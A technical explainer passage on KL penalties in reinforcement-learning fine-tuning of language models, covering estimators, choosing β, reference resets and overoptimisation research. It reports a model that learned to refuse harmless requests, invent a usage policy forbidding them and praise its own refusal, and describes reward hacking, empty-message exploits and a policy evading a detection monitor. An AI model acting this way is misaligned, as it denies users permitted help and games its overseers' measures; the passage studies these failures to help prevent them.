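Software normally computes only one of these terms. If the developer puts the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, automatic differentiation gives only the first term. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in most RL from human feedback with PPO, training treats it as a fixed number and uses only the second term.

For k1, the first term averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average.

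*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β between 0.05 and 1. The table shows the results alongside the average gradient in the refusal example, where one weight controls the log-odds of refusing and the correct gradient is −0.43.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient in the example | Result in training |
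|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −0.43 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.13 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | −0.30 | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward can be explained using a different refusal rate. Suppose the policy now refuses 99 per cent of the time and the reference refuses 90 per cent. A penalty towards the reference should then encourage compliance, and k1 does so by adding 2.3β to the reward when the policy complies. But k3 is never negative, so it can't add a bonus. It subtracts 6.7β when the policy complies and almost nothing when it refuses, so training makes compliance even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference.

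Putting k3 in the loss gives a biased estimate of the reverse KL gradient. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient equals that of forward KL, token by token, on text the policy has written. Forward KL is also a sensible objective to minimise, which probably explains why GRPO's use of k3 in the loss works in practice.

They still recommend k1 in the reward, which gave better results than k3 in the loss in both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology, and Llama's were 16 and 4 per cent. These comparisons use the same β for two different penalties, so some of the gap may come from one penalty being stronger. The tests also covered only mathematics and science, so they don't show which arrangement better preserves refusals or translation.

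Shah and colleagues left out k2 because it is a biased estimate of the KL. But when k2 is used in the loss, its gradient in the refusal example is −0.43, which is exactly correct. In longer responses, k2 and k3 in the loss are both flawed because they ignore how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

All of this assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs are often asynchronous: some machines generate responses with slightly outdated weights while others train. In that case, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. Even so, when Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle, a penalty with a β of only 0.005 kept training stable, both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Training without a penalty was unstable.

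The practical lesson is to check which estimator a training library uses, and where, before copying a value of β from someone else's recipe.

### Choosing β

Most developers fix β at a small value, but published comparisons don't agree on which value is best, or even on whether a larger one is safer:

- In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a β of 0.001 beat 0.04 on three of four measures. With the larger value, the model produced long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps.
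- In *Where to Look* (2026), GRPO made a model worse at moving to a target viewpoint, and a larger β limited the damage. The success rate fell from 24.8 per cent to 15.0 with a β of 0.05, and to 9.4 with a β of 0.01.
- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this.

A developer therefore has to try several values and compare them on a trade-off curve.

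**Aiming for a target KL.** Another option is to choose how far the policy may move and let the software adjust β. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL, which makes them easier to compare. The developer still has to choose the target. Lambert reports that most recent recipes have gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

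**Lowering β over time.** In their robot experiments, Cho, Im and colleagues reduced β linearly to zero. Without a penalty, the policy collapsed early. A fixed β prevented this, but the policy sometimes stopped improving too soon. The declining schedule gave the best balance of early stability and final performance. However, they wanted to stabilise early training, not preserve old behaviour. If the company used this schedule for its mathematics assistant, nothing would hold the model near the reference in the last part of training.

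**Deriving β from a statistical test.** Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, replace the choice of β with a game. An agent secretly swaps the reference model for its own policy and collects a reward for each response. A monitor reads the responses and stops the game once it is confident that they don't come from the reference. If the monitor accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the best test needs about

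ln(1/α) / KL

responses on average to detect the swap. This gives KL a concrete meaning. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a policy 0.31 nats from the reference would go unnoticed for roughly ten responses, and a policy 3 nats away for about one.

Total reward is the average reward per response times the number of responses, so the agent should maximise expected reward divided by KL. Harris and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same π* as before, with the coefficient β* equal to the highest achievable reward per nat.

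β* can be found by binary search, training a policy with a trial value of β at each step. The trial value is too small if the policy's expected reward is larger than β times its KL, and too large otherwise. Each run halves the range, so if β* is between 0 and 1, finding it to within 0.01 takes seven runs.

The method works only if the reference's average reward is negative, since otherwise the agent could deploy the reference itself and collect rewards forever. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's average reward plus a margin from every reward, and the developer still has to choose the margin. In the example with three responses, a margin of 0.1 gives a β* of about 3.0 and an exploit probability of 4.6 per cent. A margin of 0.2 lowers β* to 1.9 and raises the exploit probability to 10 per cent.

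The experiments were also very simple. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B continued the prompt "Once upon a time" and earned a reward for each character, while another model rated coherence. The method chose policies near the bend of the trade-off curve, where adding length starts to reduce coherence sharply. A grid of β values with the same number of runs often missed this region for Qwen. But the monitor detected the policy chosen for Qwen after an average of 1.08 responses, so the policy with the best reward per nat can be far from the reference.

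### Moving the reference during training

As a policy improves, its distance from a fixed reference grows, and the penalty may start to outweigh the reward. Some developers then reset the reference, replacing it with a copy of the current policy.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure for image generators. It resets the reference whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps if it doesn't. It also penalises only the images whose scores look suspicious, about 10 per cent of each batch, which it identifies by comparing the reward with the scores from two other reward models.

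They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, and checked image quality with a preference score that played no part in training. The base model had a text score of 0.58 and a preference score of 9.70. After 600 steps, the results were as follows:

| Training | Text score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| Resets and selective penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 |

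Using resets and selective penalties together recovered most of the text score lost under the ordinary penalty, but preserved image quality less well. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

If the policy reaches its optimum before each reset, the formula for π* implies that every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). After n rounds, the policy is the same as if the developer had divided β by n at the start. In the example with three responses, five rounds at β = 5 lead exactly to the β = 1 row of the table, where the exploit has a probability of 50 per cent. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.1 nats, yet it ends up 1.67 nats from the original model. Resets alone therefore slow a policy's drift without limiting how far it goes. A developer who uses them should keep the original model and measure KL from that too.

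The same is true in supervised training. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) compares a fixed reference with a target that, in each round, mixes a fraction α of the new data distribution into the current policy. If the model matches every target, the original model's share of the mixture after t rounds is (1 − α)ᵗ. With α = 0.1, 12 per cent is left after 20 rounds, and the policy eventually converges to the new data, whereas with a fixed reference it stops partway.

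### Using corrected responses as the reference

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) use the reference model to correct the policy's work instead of comparing the two models' probabilities. In their coding experiments, the reference receives the problem, the policy's program and the program's reward. They instruct it to copy a fully correct program word for word and to repair any other. If the new version earns a higher reward, training raises the policy's probability of producing it. Otherwise, training does not use it.

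They tested this on dialogue and programming with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward levelled off with an ordinary KL penalty, rose and then collapsed without any constraint, and kept rising with corrected responses. They also trained a small Qwen coding model. Its average score on four programming benchmarks rose from 25.2 to 29.3 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and to 33.0 when they added the corrections. Adding them made training take 48 per cent longer.

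The Llama comparison tested the ordinary penalty under difficult conditions, because Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with that penalty began to collapse, then adjusted β to make it stable again. More importantly, this method isn't designed to preserve old behaviour. The policy's KL from the original model rose throughout, and the second test covered only programming. The method also can't correct an exploit that already earns the maximum score, because the reference copies it.

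### The same penalty in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no reward, but developers can add a KL penalty to its loss. The example answers are fixed, so the software can compare the two models' full distributions at each token without sampling.

A small penalty has little effect on plain SFT. With forward KL and a coefficient λ, the loss at each position is lowest when the policy is a weighted average of the correct token, with weight 1/(1 + λ), and the reference's predictions, with weight λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.05, a correct token that the reference gave a probability of 1 per cent can still rise to about 95 per cent.

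Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combine the penalty with a change to the SFT loss itself. An existing method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives it. A token with a probability of 1 per cent then counts a hundredth as much as in plain SFT, so surprising examples pull on the model less. But DFT increasingly concentrates on examples that the model already finds likely, and in medical training the model drifted far from its starting point. Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) adds a forward KL penalty to DFT:

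loss = −p · ln π(y) + λ · KL(π₀‖π),

where p is the current probability of the correct token, which training treats as a constant.

The table shows average scores after training on 10,000 examples, with LLaMA-2-7B for the medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics.

| Method | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.38 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 16.73 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 30.95 | 16.79 |
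| DFT | 29.19 | 27.77 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 28.75 |

The penalty made no difference to SFT in mathematics and lowered SFT's medical score, but it raised DFT's medical score by almost 13 points. In mathematics, most of the gain came from DFT, which did slightly better than ASFT when trained on 30,000 examples. Forward KL worked better than reverse KL on the medical questions, and the best λ was around 0.1.

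These results show that ASFT helps a model learn, but not that it reduces forgetting. Zhu and colleagues tested the skills they were training and acknowledge that they didn't systematically study what the model might lose.

The company Writer has since used ASFT to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, to use software tools (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*). Writer chose a coefficient of 0.1 after twelve development runs. Some of those runs used 0.02, but with a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The report mainly compares the trained model with Writer's previous model, so it's unclear how much of GLM-5.2's other abilities the training preserved.

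Their penalty also differs from the original in that it applies k3 to the tokens of the training examples, so it compares the two models only on the correct token, not on the full distribution. If each token's probability could move independently, this loss would keep any correct token with a reference probability below 2.5 per cent close to that probability. The model would then mostly learn to do more often what it already tended to do. This may suit Writer's data, because a student model produced the examples itself, guided only by an outline of an expert's solution.

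### Leaving the penalty out

Many recent recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) left it out of the training objective, and *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, followed DAPO in omitting it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO to stop GRPO from making wrong answers longer, and this method also omits the penalty.

There is less need for a KL penalty when the reward comes from an answer checker, because a checker, unlike a learned reward model, is just as accurate far from the reference as near it.

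The penalty can also hinder learning. Ma and colleagues summarise the argument that the best policy may be far from the reference, and that a penalty stops training from reaching it. The problem is worse for long answers because the penalty adds up over tokens. If the policy diverges from the reference by 0.01 nats per token and the penalty is in the reward with a β of 0.04, a 5,000-token solution loses 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model.

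The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes continue this trend. Lambert says GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up improvement in RL, and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 onwards have no reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. For learned rewards, Lambert still describes the KL penalty as the most popular choice. Some developers who drop the penalty use LoRA to limit changes to the weights instead.

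Developers of agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. In long tasks, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, either because the generating software has out-of-date weights or because the two programs calculate differently. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks went beyond ten turns, while tasks with fewer than five caused no trouble. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 handle this by ignoring tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. Like clipping, this keeps each update reliable but doesn't hold the policy near the original model.

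The company with the mathematics assistant has a reliable answer checker, so it can reasonably start with β at zero and run the reference model only every few hundred steps, to measure drift on translation and refusal prompts.

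## How behaviour changes despite a KL penalty

A KL penalty controls an average over the policy's responses to the training prompts. Some harmful changes barely raise this average, so the KL can stay low throughout a run that still produces a worse model. The risk is greatest with learned rewards, which are accurate only near the reference.

### Rare extreme outputs are cheap

If the reference gives a certain response with probability q, and training raises this to a larger but still small probability α, the KL increases by only about α · ln(α/q). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, build their argument on this formula. With q at one in a billion and α at one in a thousand, the cost is

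0.001 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.014 nats,

or 0.013 after a small correction for the other responses, which all become slightly less likely. The response is now a million times as common, but at a β of 0.04 the penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.0005. If the reward model mistakenly gives this response 1,000 points, the average reward rises by a whole point.

Whether such scores exist depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare among the reference's responses. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. The table shows the KL divergence from the reference needed to raise the average reward by at least 10 points if the policy scores above t with probability 10/t.

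| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t after training | KL with a heavy tail, 1/t³ | KL with a light tail, e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL required shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, it stays near its starting level at such a low KL, even as the proxy reward rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

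With a light-tailed reward, a small KL allows only a small gain. A more hopeful theorem applies when the true reward and the reward model's error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If the true reward also has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β approaches zero. Unlike the heavy-tailed result, this theorem assumes independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate that assumption.

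They also tested the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores looked light-tailed on random tokens, as did Starling's on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores found only poor exploits. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so an exploit that requires less divergence may exist.

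The simplest protection is a reward with an upper limit. An answer checker that gives 0 or 1 can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, and a developer can clip the scores of a learned reward model. Clipping is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a large one.

Another option is to penalise large probability ratios more heavily. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, whose order-2 version is ln Σ P(y)²/Q(y). For the one-in-a-billion response, this is 6.9 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.013. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

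The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. Common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so the experiments made the tail heavy artificially by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off. Some of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because every run used a β of 1 and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL.

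Average reward and average KL are poor ways to detect this failure. If the policy uses an exploit once in a thousand responses, 60 per cent of batches of 512 responses won't contain it. Developers should also log the highest reward and the largest log ratio in each batch, and read the responses that produced them.

### The penalty may only stop training early

Even without extreme scores, a larger β may do no more than end the same process sooner. The classic evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of responses. The gold model's score served as the true reward, so they could measure it throughout training. It rose and then fell, following the curve

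R = d · (a − b ln d), with d = √KL,

where a and b depend on the proxy model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is three times b, for example, the true reward peaks at a KL of about 55 nats.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the true reward levelled off earlier, but at any given KL it was the same as without a penalty. The proxy reward at that KL was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues likened the penalty's effect on the true reward to early stopping, and warned that the result could depend heavily on other training settings.

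In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 as the judge. As KL increased, quality again rose and then fell, and the same formula fitted the results. With a weak constraint, most of the largest models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Quality generally fell less in larger models.

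Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge. They tried KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and evaluated the trained policies with the much larger model that had supplied the judge's training labels. The policies exploited the judge in a similar way at every value.

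**How much KL the data can support.** Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best response among those 2M. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the reference is at most

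σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly ln(pM), further KL adds risk but no achievable gain.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. If p is 1, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 7.1 nats and 300,000 support about 13.3. Using 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37 per cent.

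Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, and ln M accounted for 99.0 per cent. When the labels were noisy, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). It is therefore more certain that the peak gain grows slowly with M than that it follows either formula.

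For each prompt, they generated 8,192 responses from the reference instead of training a policy, then either picked the one with the highest proxy score or reweighted them all using the formula for π*. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that RL needs far more KL than this kind of selection for the same improvement, so a developer can't use ln(pM) directly as the target KL for an RL run. In practice, a policy trained on a small set of comparisons should stay closer to the reference.

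If the KL penalty's coefficient, β, affects only the stopping point, a developer can drop the penalty, save regular checkpoints and keep the best one. The route a policy takes during training can also matter, though. In theory, resetting the reference during training is equivalent to lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards, but the runs with resets had significantly higher true rewards.

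*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward. Making the reward more pessimistic addresses the flaw more directly.

Detecting overoptimisation requires an independent measure of quality, because KL alone can't show where it starts. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was severely overoptimised at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. Waiting for the proxy reward to level off doesn't work either, since the true reward may already be falling by then. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends deciding when to stop based on evidence of quality that the training can't influence.

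A second AI judge may not be independent enough. In other runs by Liu and colleagues, a model trained without a KL penalty learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. It earned high scores from both the judge used in training and the gold-standard judge. It also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A person reading a few of the responses would have noticed the problem immediately.

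### Averages hide concentrated changes

The first few words of a response can determine the rest. Suppose one prompt in a thousand in a training set is a dangerous request. The reference refuses 99.9 per cent of these requests, but after training the policy complies with 99 per cent of them. If the policy then continues as the reference would after agreeing, all of the divergence comes from the opening words. The KL is 6.8 nats on the dangerous requests but only 0.007 nats averaged over all prompts, or about 0.00001 nats per token for 500-token responses.

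An experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) produced a concentrated change of this kind. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral, which was also the reference, played the student. The policy earned a reward for each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. Cohen and colleagues built a hard limit into the policy instead of using a penalty, so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

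With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting this pattern used a large part of the KL budget, but after a few empty messages Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat policy in 85 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat policy in 89 per cent.

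Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without changing the total KL budget, which lowered the KL per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a lower KL per token might suggest a policy closer to the reference. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL per response or conversation, not KL per token.

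Averaging over prompts still hides the KL totals of individual responses. Developers can report KL separately for each type of prompt and look at the highest values as well as the mean. They can also mark the tokens with the largest log ratios. If these tokens cluster at the beginning of responses to one type of request, this suggests that the policy has changed its decision about that request, even if the rest of the text looks familiar.

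If a behaviour matters but the prompts that elicit it are rare, a separate KL penalty on those prompts keeps the other prompts from diluting the signal. This does not help with prompts that training never uses. The penalty works only while it is part of the objective, so later training without it can bring back behaviour the penalty had suppressed.

### Similar actions can lead to different outcomes

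Small changes in an agent's action probabilities can greatly change the outcome of a long task. Suppose an agent can leave a safe course at any step and can never return. At each step on the course, the reference leaves with probability 0.001 and the policy with probability 0.02, so the KL between their actions is only 0.04 nats per step. After 100 steps, the reference has left the course in 10 per cent of runs and the policy in 87 per cent. The KL over the whole task is 1.8 nats, so here too the total is a better warning of the change in behaviour than the per-step average.

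*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this problem in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin treatment for diabetes. In the insulin task, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could choose doses only slightly smaller than the reference policy's and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They propose comparing the situations that each policy reaches, not just its choices in each situation. The occupancy measure records how often a policy is in situation s and takes action a:

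μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The sum runs over time steps t, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight. To compare two occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the reference's. They use its output as an estimate of the log ratio in the penalty.

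Their theory favours the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P²/Q − 1, over KL. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the reference's behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

If r is 0.6 and both the proxy gain and χ² are 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. If χ² is 2 instead, the lower bound is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference. A developer can't calculate this bound exactly, because finding r requires knowing the true reward.

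The table shows the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
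| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

A KL penalty on actions prevented the disasters in the second row but brought essentially no improvement over the reference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Occupancy penalties achieved most of the possible improvement in glucose control but little of it in the pandemic task. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, so a developer would probably do somewhat worse.

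For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, because there are no later situations to reach. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ more as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations. According to Kwa and colleagues, a KL penalty still has its weakness with heavy-tailed rewards when it is applied to occupancy instead of actions.

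Developers have to look at the outcomes of whole runs to notice this failure. For a coding agent, they could compare the files changed, the commands run and the state of the project with the reference model's results on the same tasks. If a simple classifier can easily tell the two models' results apart while the KL per action stays low, small differences between actions are building up over each run.

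### The reference may permit what its makers would reject

Keeping a policy close to a flawed reference can make it less accurate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one experiment, training made such answers rarer than in the starting model. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 undid this by pulling the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

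A reference can also permit bad behaviour because it is uncertain. Developers may want the policy to act like people they trust, but the penalty compares it with a model that only imitates those people. Suppose a trusted teacher never insults a student, while a model of the teacher gives insults a probability of 1 per cent. The KL from the teacher to the model is just 0.01 nats, so the model is a close imitation by this measure. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL from the model, but its KL from the teacher is infinite because it sometimes insults students and the teacher never does.

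Cohen and colleagues argue that RL can exploit this uncertainty, and that better imitation won't necessarily prevent it. Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could explain the teacher's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a slightly longer version that behaves identically until a new event occurs, then pursues the highest reward. Past data can't rule out the longer version, because the event has never happened.

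If this switch adds 10 bits to the program, the imitator gives the longer program about a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one. A policy that follows the longer program then has a KL of at most about 7 nats from the imitator, however long it keeps pursuing the reward. More training data helps very little, since simple new events keep occurring. The theorem is most worrying when the event is easy to describe and the highest proxy reward requires unsafe behaviour.

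Nobody can build this ideal imitator, and Mixtral is not one. The teacher experiment supports only the part of the argument that a language model gives simple but unnatural behaviour enough probability for RL to amplify it. Cohen and colleagues guess, plausibly but without measuring it, that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the silent policy was more than 10 nats from real conversations, even when it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

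Switching to another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation works worse than limiting KL, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward. This happens even if the reference is the trusted person's exact policy.

One proposed alternative is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted person. If three models give an insult probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 per cent, the reference gives it zero, and a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference can never use it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, a policy within a KL budget of this reference is guaranteed to be within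 the same budget of the trusted person.

No one yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. A small set of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models could miss the same possibility. The set could still serve as a check. If its models disagree sharply about a response that the policy has started to favour, a low KL from one of them is weak evidence that the response is acceptable, and a person should read the response.

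## Guarding against reward errors without a KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages every unusual response, including good ones. Developers can instead target reward errors directly, so that overrated responses score lower and the policy can safely move further from the reference. They can combine several reward models, cap rewards, train the reward model to score conservatively, or steer training away from regions where the reward changes abruptly.

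### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job. If its members make different mistakes, an exploit that fools one of them usually won't fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k:

mean: μ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

lowest: min rᵢ

variance-reduced: μ − λσ²

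Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. This example uses five members and a λ of 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.99 |

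The mean still ranks the first exploit above the good answer, while the two conservative rules don't. No rule catches the second exploit.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of gold-model set-up as Gao and colleagues, but with five small proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the conservative rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding one with a β of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this took a β of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final true reward.

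Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can make low values more likely, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence this takes. The resulting cautious reward is

r̃ = −β ln E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where the average runs over the ensemble. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

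The variance rule can be very inaccurate when the scores are far from normally distributed. For the exploit that fools one member, the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.22, but the variance rule gives −1.52, which is lower than any member's score. Estimating the variance from only five members is also unreliable, with a typical error of 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's higher moments would be even worse.

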